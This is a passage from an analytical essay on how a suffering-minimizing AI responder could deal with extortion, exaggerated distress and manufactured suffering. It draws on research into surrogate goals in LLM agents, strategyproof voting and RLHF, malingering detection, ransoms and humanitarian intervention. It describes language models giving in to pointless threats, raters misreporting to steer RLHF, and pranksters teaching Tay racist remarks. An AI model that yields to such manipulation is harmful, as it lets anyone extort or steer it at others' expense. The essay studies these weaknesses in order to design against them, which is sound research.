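Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) were the first to try the method in a language model, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In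 the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost to spread. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something nobody cared about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. A method succeeded if the model then gave in to the surrogate threat about as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

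- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers
- a three-step procedure that asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

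Each step of the procedure took place in a separate conversation, so the model that decided whether to give in never saw the harmless threat. This deals with the caravan problem crudely, because the model can't take a threat less seriously if it doesn't know the threat is harmless.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The three-step procedure did best on side effects, which the researchers tested by measuring how much each method changed the model's choices in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

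| Method | Approximate change in the chance of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with the model reasoning first | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step procedure and fine-tuning also had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt lowered some scores, notably those of Claude 3 Opus, mainly because the model refused to answer more often. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall, but it didn't work with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

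The study's models date from about 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No one played the threatener, so the study shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that an extortionist would believe this and choose the harmless one. The models also had only two options, giving in or not. A real target might call the police or offer a compromise, and it is less clear what the matching response to a surrogate threat would be.

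The preliminary tests produced a more worrying result for the responder. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. To get usable results, the researchers had to instruct the models to ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user and give in to highly effective ones. They suggest that models give in to pointless threats because, in training text, a person who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

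A model that behaves like this in effect has every possible surrogate as a goal, including ones a threatener can target without giving anything up. Anybody can then extort it without hurting anyone or risking anything. A good surrogate goal must make the model vulnerable to a much narrower set of threats, so a designer would have to remove the general vulnerability first.

### Distress that isn't a threat

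A surrogate goal works by replacing a harmful event that hasn't happened yet. The music lover's ear is already trained and the music lover is already in distress, so there is nothing to replace. Offering to treat a burned banknote as equally bad wouldn't make the office any quieter. It also wouldn't have stopped the training, because the music lover wanted the trained ear for its own sake.

Redirection might do more against people who produce suffering only to get a response. Before the interest group builds AIs that suffer when exposed to certain political views, the responder could announce that it will give the same weight to equally expensive programs that feel nothing. A group that only wanted the political result could build those instead. That would prevent real suffering, but the responder would still restrict other people's speech, now for the sake of programs without feelings. Groups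 that would never have created a suffering mind could also make such programs with a clear conscience. I think this would be worth considering only if the suffering were extreme and the responder couldn't prevent it in any other way.

The method is useless against inflated distress. Nobody feels the exaggerated part of a claimant's pain, so there is no harm to redirect, and a surrogate goal would not help the people who lose relief because of the lie.

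People who threaten to hurt themselves fall between these cases. A calculating claimant might switch to burning money, which would be a gain. Someone in despair probably wouldn't, and a responder that suggested the switch would have badly misunderstood what they were asking for.

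## Whether true reports of distress can be told from inflated ones

When a claimant calls a mild backache agony, the responder has to either find out that the backache is mild or divide relief in a way that makes exaggeration pointless. Redirecting threats doesn't help here, because the claimant hasn't made one.

Much of the disagreement between the views depends on how well a responder can tell true reports of distress from inflated ones. If it could see exactly how distressed everyone was, nobody would gain by inflating a report, and the view that suffering counts whatever its cause would lose one of its main practical drawbacks. If it could also see how people came to be distressed, it could decline to relieve the distress that the music lover's trained ear causes, as luck egalitarians recommend, or refuse only those who made themselves suffer in order to get relief. Public standards of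 need and blanket refusals are attractive largely because responders can't see how distressed people are or how they came to be so.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain by lying

Economists call a procedure strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. Many familiar procedures are not strategyproof. Suppose an office of nine can afford one improvement. Four people want soundproofing most, then heating, then lighting. Three want heating, then soundproofing, then lighting. The other two want lighting, then heating, then soundproofing. If everyone votes for their favourite, soundproofing wins with four votes. But if the two who want lighting most vote for heating instead, heating wins with five, and they avoid soundproofing, the option they like least.

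In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, either the same person always gets their favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. A more general theorem of Gibbard's covers procedures in which people give scores, so asking everyone for a number from 0 to 10 doesn't solve the problem either. Drawing one name at random and letting that person choose gives nobody a reason to misreport, but it ignores what the other eight want.

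The theorem doesn't apply directly to dividing relief between A and B, because it assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order, whereas A and B each want more relief. Suppose the responder always hands out all the relief, charges nothing and leaves nothing to chance. A will send whichever report brings A the most relief, so A can be relied on to report honestly only if A's report doesn't affect A's share. The same is true of B. Since A's share is whatever B doesn't get, A's share can't depend on B's report either. The only strategyproof rule is therefore a split fixed in advance.

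The problem is milder when people have no use for relief beyond their distress. Suppose A's distress is 3 and B's is 10. The responder can give each what they ask for, up to 5 units, then give whatever is left to anyone who asked for more. A has no reason to ask for more than 3, so B gets 7, and total suffering is 4.5, compared with 12.5 under an even split. This rule wouldn't work for something people enjoy even when they aren't distressed, like the quiet room. It also gives A and B 5 units each when their distress is 14 and 10, so the person who is worse off gets nothing extra.

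### People who teach a shared robot

Gibbard's results also apply when people show what they want through their actions instead of by voting. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people, learns their goals by watching them act, and tries to maximize their combined benefit. A person who had the robot to themselves would have no reason to mislead it, but when several people share it, each would like it to favor their own goals.

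In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) worked out the most effective lie against a common method, in which the robot tries to match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose A wants a kitchen robot to spend 60 percent of its time on the sink, and B's demonstration spends 20 percent there. If A demonstrates 60 percent, the robot settles on 40, but if A scrubs the sink the whole time, the average is the 60 percent A wanted. Strategic teachers therefore exaggerate their likes and dislikes. A computer could find the best lie very quickly, so the difficulty of working it out does not protect the robot.

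Teachers don't always gain by lying. In the earlier paper's simulation, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other teacher's goals overlapped with theirs, and by misleading the robot when the goals conflicted. People also gain less by lying when they have to live with what they demonstrate. A, for example, may not enjoy spending a day at the sink. In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues proved that honesty becomes everyone's best choice once they care enough about the direct results of their demonstration, compared with what the robot does afterwards. In a vote among three people with three options, they found that a third of possible preferences gave someone a reason to vote strategically when voting had no direct consequences, but only a ninth did when the direct consequences mattered as much as the robot's later action.

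Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks could get them into trouble. That seems likely, but people would also be less willing to complain honestly about their employer from a work account.

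People have the same incentive to exaggerate when they report distress, but the remedy only partly carries over. Instead of asking who minds the hum, the responder could watch who leaves their desk to work in a draughty stairwell. Anyone faking would then have to sit in the stairwell, but so would the people who really can't bear the hum. The discomfort would also have to be large compared with the benefit of getting the quiet room, since a few cold afternoons won't deter someone who expects to use it for years.

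Watching people choose also reveals little about how strongly they feel. Suppose one person gets 0.6 units of benefit from the first of three options, 0.4 from the second and none from the third, while another gets the reverse. The second option is best overall, with a total of 0.8, but neither person would choose it, so a responder that saw only their favourites would miss it.

### Raters who train a language model

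Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program uses their choices to estimate how much people value different answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high estimates. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when raters have different preferences and choose their feedback to steer the model towards their own.

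In one of their examples, answer X is worth 1/2 to each of two raters, while answer Y is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, the system chooses X, because X's total is 1 and Y's is 3/4. But the first rater can pretend to dislike whatever the second one values. X then seems to be worth nothing to the first rater, so its apparent total drops to 1/2, and the system chooses Y, whose total is still 3/4. The first rater gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. In the office, A could do the same by claiming that whatever comforts B is painful to A.

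One liar can do much more damage than this. For a recent method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which a single strategic rater, however many raters there are, makes the result almost as bad as possible by claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. For example, suppose 99 raters each gain 1 unit from X and nothing from Y, while one gains nothing from X and 0.01 from Y. If that one claims to gain 100 from Y, the system chooses Y, and the total benefit falls from 99 to 0.01.

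This worst case requires that one person be able to claim as much as all the others combined, and the same is true of distress. If 500 units of relief were available for a hundred people, one person who falsely reported 510 units of distress would receive all of it. A lower cap on reports would prevent this, but it would also hide the agony of someone whose distress really was 510.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that, with k raters, a strategyproof method in some cases achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, under which such a method can do little besides follow one rater's wishes or choose between two fixed options. Suppose a hundred raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice would give a total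 of 99, but a method that follows one rater gives about 1. The 1/k figure describes the worst case and doesn't show how such methods usually perform. If the raters agreed on a favourite, for example, following one of them would lose nothing.

Their alternative is to take the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature separately. If three people report 4, 6 and 14, the median is 6, and it stays at 6 if the third person says 40. The average would rise from 8 to nearly 17. Anyone whose true preference is above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher number, and reporting a lower one can only move the result away from what they want.

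This works only if the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. The method is also only approximately strategyproof, because the program estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and errors in the estimates can create small rewards for lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper limit on those rewards that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons make the limit ten times smaller.

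A median would be useful for estimating how much distress a common condition usually causes. One person's exaggeration would have almost no effect on it, and only a colluding majority could set it at will. It can't be used to decide how much relief A should get compared with B, because that depends on how A feels. It can also fail to reflect a minority in agony. If 51 people out of a hundred feel nothing and 49 have distress 50, the median is 0 and the average is 24.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues' argument that the method loses little welfare treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters. That is reasonable when preferences spread evenly around the average, but not in a lopsided case like this one, and severe suffering is usually lopsided.

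### Charging for claims

Economists' standard way to encourage honest reports is to charge people for the harm their reports do to others. Fickinger and colleagues mention such payments, though their own method doesn't use them. Suppose the responder in our model starts from an even split and charges A for any extra suffering A's report causes B. If A reports 14, B's suffering rises from 12.5 to 24.5, so A must pay a sum of money that hurts A as much as 12 units of suffering.

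| A's true distress | A reports | A suffers | Charge | A's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 4.5 | 12 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 10 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 24.5 | 12 | 36.5 |

A now does best by telling the truth in both cases. The charge adds B's losses to A's own, so A wants the same division as the responder.

Paying the same sum doesn't hurt everyone equally. For a rich colleague it might be no worse than 3 units of suffering, and a false report of 14 would then reduce their total loss from 12.5 to 7.5. For a poor colleague it might be as bad as 24 units. Even if their distress really was 14, reporting it would leave them with a loss of 48.5, compared with 40.5 if they said nothing. Giving everyone equal tokens, as in the office version of Dworkin's auction, removes the advantage of wealth, but someone with several ailments will run out of tokens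 first. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

### Ordeals

A responder can also make people give up something other than money. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) calls such requirements ordeals, meaning "deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in health care. They quote a case in which one person would gain 100 units of welfare from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each applicant deters the second person but not the first, who still gains 89.

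Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* describes ordeals such as waiting as a dead-weight loss, because nobody receives what the applicant gives up. This is a serious drawback for an AI that minimizes suffering, since the ordeal adds to the suffering the AI is trying to reduce.

In the model, someone whose distress is 10 can cut their suffering by 8 by claiming 14, so an ordeal must add slightly more than 8 units of suffering to deter them. Someone whose distress really is 14 will still accept it, because the extra relief spares them 16 units, so the ordeal separates the two perfectly. To deter false claims of 30, it must add slightly more than 12.5 units. The table shows total suffering when A's claim is true.

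| A's true distress | Even split, ignoring reports | A believed, no ordeal | A believed after an ordeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| 30 | 325 | 250 | 262.5 |

In the first row, an ordeal that works as intended leaves more suffering than ignoring reports. It adds at least 8 units to A's suffering, while the better division of relief prevents only 4. In the second row, the ordeal is clearly worthwhile compared with an even split. Ordeals therefore suit cases where genuine claimants are much worse off than anyone likely to impersonate them.

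Even then, the ordeal has to be no harder for people in distress than for everyone else. Suppose applicants for the good chair must stand in a queue, and standing there lowers a person's welfare by 20 units if they have a bad back and by 6 if they are healthy. A genuine claimant who would gain 16 units from the chair gives up, while an impostor who would gain 8 stays.

An ordeal may be unnecessary if the responder can offer help that impostors don't want. An office could offer the treatment that makes the hum bearable, or take the comfortable sofa out of the quiet room. MIT's *14.41 Public Economics, 2002 Section Handout #11* (2002) presents Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument that providing goods instead of cash can improve targeting when some applicants are "impostors", such as people who could earn more but reduce their income to qualify for welfare.

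### How many honest people a test turns away

A responder can also try to catch false claims rather than deter them. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and has a test that catches 90 percent of false claims but wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones. If it rejects every flagged claim, it rejects 45 false claims and about 48 true ones, so slightly more than half of the claims it rejects are true.

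If each claim is a report of 14 in our two-person model, rejecting a true one and accepting a false one are equally bad, since each adds 4 units of suffering. The responder makes about 53 mistakes with the test and 50 without it, when it accepts every false claim, so believing everyone would be slightly better. The test reduces suffering only if more than about 5.3 percent of claims are false. These figures leave out deterrence, and if believing everyone would double the number of false claims to 100, keeping the test is clearly better.

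The two kinds of mistake differ more in the harm they do when the reported distress is severe. Rejecting a true report of 30 adds 75 units of suffering, while accepting a false one adds 25. The same test is worthwhile here only if more than one in seven such reports is false. A responder should therefore be more reluctant to reject reports of worse distress, even though this makes it safer to exaggerate more.

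Malingering means deliberately inventing or exaggerating symptoms for some outside gain, such as sick leave or an insurance payment. According to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026), estimates of how many people malinger range from about 5 percent in clinical samples to over 50 percent in forensic ones.

Real tests can also be much worse than the one in the example. McMahon, Craig and Cameron (2025), in *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, gave telephone questionnaires to 40 injured workers in Sydney and 40 uninjured volunteers. Each volunteer took part four times under different aliases, twice answering honestly and twice faking a work injury. People who fake tend to report too much, so the researchers treated very high scores as a sign of faking. A cut-off that flagged 5 percent of the injured workers caught 29 percent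 of the faked injuries on a standard pain questionnaire and 25 percent on its short form.

The table applies the 29 percent figure to 1,000 claims, along with the better test from the example.

| Share of false claims | Test | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Example | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 5% | Questionnaire | 14 | 48 | 23% |
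| 50% | Example | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50% | Questionnaire | 144 | 25 | 85% |

The questionnaire may be slightly better than this, because McMahon and colleagues think the two injured workers it flagged were probably exaggerating. But the volunteers didn't know the cut-off, and an experienced claimant could learn to report severe pain while staying just below it. McMahon and colleagues note that a similar method in a widely used personality test works less well against people who have learned about the test or the condition they are faking.

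### Faces and implausible symptoms

Some researchers have tried to detect faked pain without relying on what people say. Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic decoding of facial movements reveals deceptive pain expressions*, used a computer to analyse videos of faces. According to a 2026 review, *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, the computer was 85 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for trained human observers. The review also reports a study of 26 people in which a machine was 88 percent accurate and humans 49 percent, about what they would get by guessing. Both studies used a standard laboratory cold test to cause the real pain. According to UC San Diego, people use the same facial muscles for real and faked pain, so the computer has to rely on how the movements unfold over time.

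These results are impressive, but an accuracy of 85 percent isn't enough when few claims are false. If the machine judged 85 percent of both real and faked pain correctly, it would catch about 43 of the 50 false claims in our example and wrongly reject about 143 of the 950 true ones. Brief pain in a laboratory also differs from a backache that has lasted for years. And anyone with access to similar software could practise in front of it until their faked expression passed as real.

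Observers can rate faked pain lower than real pain even when nobody asks them to look for liars. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* (Zanelli, Lui and colleagues, 2025), 24 women watched videos of people showing real pain as their hands were pricked, people pretending to be in pain, and people hiding real pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the women gave the faked expressions a higher average score than the genuine ones for expressiveness, 5.2 against 4.2, but a lower one for pain, 3.5 against 4.0. The half-point difference in pain is too small to identify an individual liar, because ratings within each group varied by about 3 points. People hiding real pain received an average pain score of 3.2, slightly below those pretending. A responder that relied on faces could therefore give more relief to someone faking pain than to someone hiding it.

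Another approach is to ask about symptoms that no illness should cause. Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025), in *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain*, gave 75 patients a questionnaire that mixed ordinary complaints with implausible ones, such as whether certain sounds affected their memory. Doctors had diagnosed all 75 with chronic pain, but the test flagged about 36 percent of them for giving too many implausible answers about physical symptoms. The odds of being flagged rose by 12 percent for each extra point on a 33-point scale of how the pain felt physically.

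This error is dangerous for a suffering-minimizer because the test is most likely to reject those in the most pain. Patients who were receiving disability benefits or involved in lawsuits also gave more implausible answers about their memory and emotions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Smith and colleagues took pain into account. The study had only 27 such patients, so it could easily have missed a real effect of financial incentives. Smith and colleagues stress that people can give implausible answers without meaning to deceive anyone.

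Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain*, argue that no validated objective test can measure chronic pain. They criticize a review that found exaggeration in 17 to 67 percent of people undergoing medical assessments for legal or insurance purposes. All 11 of its chronic pain studies came from the same group of authors, mostly used records from one psychology practice, and may have counted some patients more than once. That is a strong reason to distrust the high figures for chronic pain, though it doesn't show that exaggeration is rare.

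Clarke and colleagues also point out that patients may emphasize their suffering because people have repeatedly disbelieved them. Suspicion can therefore cause some of the exaggeration it is meant to detect. Similarly, if a responder discounts everyone's reports, honest people have to exaggerate to get the right share of help. Such a responder can't treat a high distress rating as proof of bad faith.

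Even a perfect test of pain wouldn't show where the pain came from. The music lover would pass it, and so would someone who trained their ear only to get the quiet room. Dates and records may help more than facial expressions in telling them apart. If the person began training before anyone knew there would be a quiet room, they can't have done it to get one. If they began the week after the responder announced its rule, the responder has some reason for suspicion, although people also take up music for reasons unrelated to the office.

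## Whether people produce suffering when relief follows from it

If people rarely produce suffering, in themselves or others, to get a response, a responder can relieve all suffering without much risk, and most of the case for refusing disappears. Governments, insurers and charities have responded to suffering for long enough to provide some evidence. People who expect help may take fewer precautions or report more distress than they feel, but neither counts as manufacturing suffering.

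### Benefits and disaster aid

In January 1987, Canada's main disability programme raised its benefits by 36 percent, while Quebec's separate programme left them unchanged. Jonathan Gruber's *Disability Insurance Benefits and Labor Supply* (2000) compared older men under the two programmes and found that the number not working rose by about 3 percent for each 10 percent rise in benefits. *Workers' Compensation and Injury Duration* (1995), by Bruce Meyer, Kip Viscusi and David Durbin, found a similar response among injured workers after Kentucky and Michigan raised their maximum weekly payments. This increased benefits only for high earners, who then stayed off work 3 to 4 percent longer for each 10 percent rise, while low earners didn't change their behaviour.

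None of this shows that anybody became more ill. Someone with a bad back may work through the pain when benefits are low and rest when they are higher, which could reduce suffering. Others may exaggerate their pain. Deaths are a useful check because they are hard to exaggerate and almost nobody would choose to die for a benefit. If generous benefits made workers careless, more of them should die at work. But Michael Moore and Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that fatal accidents in the United States would be up to a third more common without workers' compensation. Firms with more claims pay higher premiums, which gives the people best placed to prevent accidents a reason to make work safer.

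A few people injure themselves for insurance money, but this is so unusual that one small town is notorious for it. Vernon, Florida, became known as Nub City because so many residents claimed for lost hands and feet around the 1950s and early 1960s. Insurers suspected that many of them had shot themselves, but had trouble proving it.

Disaster aid mainly affects how people prepare. In *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding Out of Flood Insurance* (2013), Paul Raschky and colleagues compared households in Austria and Germany, whose governments help flood victims in different ways. People who expected relief were less willing to pay for insurance, and the effect was stronger where relief was more certain. A 2018 study by Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Raschky suggests a smaller effect in the United States. After the federal government gave grants to flooded households,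 people bought slightly less coverage the next year, but just as many bought insurance.

Many people without flood insurance don't think they will be flooded. When Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed American homeowners in the 1970s, most of those without insurance expected no government help. An uninsured house floods no more often than an insured one, so expected aid adds to suffering only if it leads people to build in dangerous places or neglect their flood defences. Falling insurance sales don't show that it has this effect.

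### Whether ransoms bring more kidnappings

People who kidnap for ransom produce suffering because they expect a response. It is unclear how many more people they kidnap when somebody pays.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, give the clearest evidence of an effect. They used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at dates that aren't fixed in advance, and applied it to three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten Western countries with a reputation for paying. Depending on the group, successful negotiations by kidnappers led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 percent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

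Other researchers have found no sign that kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews a West Point study and a study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America. Both concluded that a country's policy has little influence on how many of its citizens become hostages. A database covering 1970 to 2016 lists 356 Americans and 149 Britons kidnapped by terrorists, compared with 143 French and 108 German citizens, although France and Germany reportedly pay ransoms and the American and British governments say they don't. These totals don't adjust for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places.

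The two sets of findings may be compatible. Jenkins thinks that terrorists mostly kidnap whoever is within reach, and that criminal gangs sometimes seize people and then sell them to terrorists. If so, a French ransom makes kidnapping more profitable and endangers Americans too. Comparing nationalities would miss this effect, because the number of hostages would rise both for countries that pay ransoms and for those that refuse. However, the increase that Brandt and colleagues found could have another cause. A group that is growing stronger will probably win more concessions and kidnap more people, even if concessions don't encourage kidnapping.

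South American kidnappings from 1969 into the 1970s also give mixed evidence on whether concessions encourage more kidnapping. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. This pattern suggests that concessions encouraged kidnappers, but kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to release prisoners. Argentina's government refused too, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

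By the middle of the decade, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, and Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means. He also says that families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Paying seems to do much less harm when the people demanding money expect to be punished.

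Refusal also fails to deter kidnappers who don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something other than a concession. In the 1980s, the United States publicly refused to bargain while secretly selling arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages but kept up their supply by seizing others. Islamic State had a reason to take hostages even if the United States conceded nothing, because murdering hostages helped it attract recruits and frighten its enemies.

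### What happens to hostages when their government refuses

Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms fare much worse than those from countries that pay. The table uses figures Jenkins collected from the three studies.

| | American hostages | British hostages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a recorded concession, 2001–2013 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 23.8% for the ten countries with a reputation for paying |
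| Killed by jihadist captors, 2001–2015 | 47% | 32% | 12% for Westerners other than Americans |
| Freed by jihadist captors, 2001–2016 | About 25% | About 33% | About 80% for EU hostages |

By a rough calculation, a responder that wants to reduce deaths would do better to pay, even if paying caused 87 percent more kidnappings, the top of the range that Brandt and colleagues estimated. Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 100 kidnappings and 47 deaths. If it paid, it would have 187 kidnappings, but if the death rate fell to 12 percent, about 22 hostages would die.

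But refusal may not account for the whole difference in death rates. Jenkins points out that jihadists were especially hostile to the United States, which was fighting wars against them in those years. If paying closed only half of the gap, about 30 percent of hostages would die, which means roughly 55 deaths in 187 kidnappings, more than under refusal. Paying saves lives in this example only if it brings the death rate below about 25 percent.

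The calculation leaves out the suffering of 87 more people in captivity and whatever the captors buy with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. But if the rise in kidnappings had other causes, some of the additional hostages would have been kidnapped anyway. The estimates support an incentive effect, but they don't show that refusing to pay always leads to less suffering.

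### Rebels who expected a rescue

A group that wants foreign help can also gain from suffering that its enemy inflicts. Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the prospect of rescue encourages some groups to rebel even though they know the state will retaliate against their civilians. Economists use "moral hazard" to describe how protection against a risk can encourage people to take it. For example, car insurance may lead an owner to park somewhere less secure, or to arrange the car's theft.

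Kuperman tested this explanation against three others for why a weak group might rebel: it didn't believe the threat of retaliation, it expected to be attacked whatever it did, or it thought it could win alone. He didn't separately test whether the leaders were acting strategically at all, because he thought the strong evidence for his explanation made that unnecessary. He interviewed at least a dozen leaders on the rebel side in each of the Bosnia and Kosovo conflicts, and checked their accounts against news reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents.

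Muslim leaders in Bosnia twice agreed in early 1992 to divide the republic into ethnic regions before it left Yugoslavia, but withdrew both times. They declared independence while their forces were too weak to defend it. Most had expected Serb forces to attack, and some thought several thousand people would die, as in neighbouring Croatia. About 100,000 people died, and the leaders eventually accepted a division similar to the one they had rejected. Every Muslim official Kuperman interviewed believed at the time that foreign recognition would bring protection. One influential leader said they needed to "put up a fight for long enough to bring in the international community".

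Most of this fits reckless risk-taking better than a plan to get civilians killed. The leaders wanted an independent country and accepted that others would probably die for it. Most told Kuperman that they would still have left Yugoslavia if they had known how the war would go, but only after arming themselves better and winning more foreign support. So the expectation of rescue may have affected when the war started more than whether it did.

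The evidence from Kosovo is more direct. The province's Albanians had resisted Serbian rule peacefully for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) then stepped up its attacks on Serbian police, and in 1998 government forces killed several hundred civilians while fighting it. After NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serb and Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 people and drove 850,000 out of the province. A founder of the KLA said he meant his attacks to make the enemy "become more vicious". An Albanian negotiator said everyone had understood that "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer", and recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that it would take 5,000 deaths to get lasting attention.

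These statements are good evidence that some leaders saw their own people's deaths as useful, but weaker evidence of how much difference the prospect of rescue made. The KLA won, and winners may describe a war as more carefully planned than it was. But a 1993 press report already described a plan to fight until foreign forces arrived, so the leaders didn't invent the strategy afterwards. Serb and Yugoslav forces carried out the killings and were responsible for them, whatever the KLA had hoped for.

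### Critics of the moral hazard argument

In one of several replies in *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention*, edited by Crawford and Kuperman, Arman Grigorian argues that the theory explains why a minority might become bolder but not why war follows. The government can see the threat of intervention too, so it should offer the minority more, and the two sides should reach a different settlement without more violence. Kuperman gives several reasons why they might still fight. For example, each side may believe what it wants about foreign help, or the government may want to deter other groups from rebelling.

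Robert Rauchhaus objects that moral hazard requires hidden behaviour. An insurer can't see whether you locked your car, but everyone can see a rebellion, so foreign governments could make their help depend on how the rebels behave. Kosovo suggests that seeing the behaviour isn't enough to make them do so. According to minutes that Kuperman quotes, NATO's governing council described the KLA as "the main initiator of the violence" before the bombing, and NATO still intervened on its side. NATO acted like Buchanan's Samaritan, who knows that the recipient has stopped working and gives anyway.

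Jon Western argues in the same book that the theory relies on a few selected cases. He notes that after 1993, ethnic and civil conflict declined while support for humanitarian intervention grew. That is hard to reconcile with a large general increase in provoked violence, though the decline had other possible causes and so doesn't prove that intervention prevents wars. Kuperman himself reports that only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a substantial rebellion in 1995. In a later article on Sudan (*Darfur*, 2009), he concludes that hopes of intervention made the rebellion larger and longer, but says that the available evidence can't completely rule out other explanations.

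Theoretical work suggests that how an outside power intervenes matters more than whether it does. In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) built a model in which the promise of rescue can encourage rebellion, as critics of intervention fear. They found that this harm shrinks if the outside power is fairly neutral and penalizes decision makers in other ways for starting a war. With suitable institutions, a stronger commitment to stop atrocities then reduces the expected number of atrocities overall.

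Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, compares two ways of intervening in a civil war like Syria's. One penalizes the government for killing civilians. The other strengthens the weaker side so that neither can win and both have to negotiate. In his model, strengthening the weaker side leads the government to commit more atrocities and makes the war last longer. Similarly, *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* finds that conflict becomes more likely if outsiders make war less destructive for everyone, whatever each side has done. Both results come from models, which don't measure how often this happens, but they show why a responder could help victims without rewarding the people who endangered them.

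### Children who bring in donations

Some orphanages depend on suffering that visitors can see. Cambodia's government and UNICEF reported in *With the Best Intentions* (2011) that the number of residential homes for children had grown by 75 percent in five years, although about three-quarters of the children had a living parent. Foreign donors and tourists paid for many of the homes. In Nepal, recruiters have given children false papers that list their parents as dead. The legal scholar Kathryn van Doore calls these children "paper orphans".

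One children's home in Battambang, Cambodia, is unusually well documented. Tara Winkler, an Australian, raised money for it, then discovered that the director was stealing the donations and that the children were catching mice to eat. In 2007 she helped move 14 of them out. One of the 14, Sinet Chan, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry into modern slavery that she had performed for visitors and that the children brought in more money when they looked poor.

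The director had two reasons to neglect the children. Spending less on food left more money to steal, and hungry children attracted more donations. Only the second reason depends on donors responding to suffering, and it is hard to say how much it added to the neglect. The national figures don't isolate the effect of donors' response to suffering either. Many parents sent their children away because they were poor and hoped the home would provide schooling, so the homes might have grown even if no donor had been moved by a child's distress. Still, a donor who gave the same money to help families keep their children would remove much of the homes' reason to recruit children.

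### How large the effect is, and when

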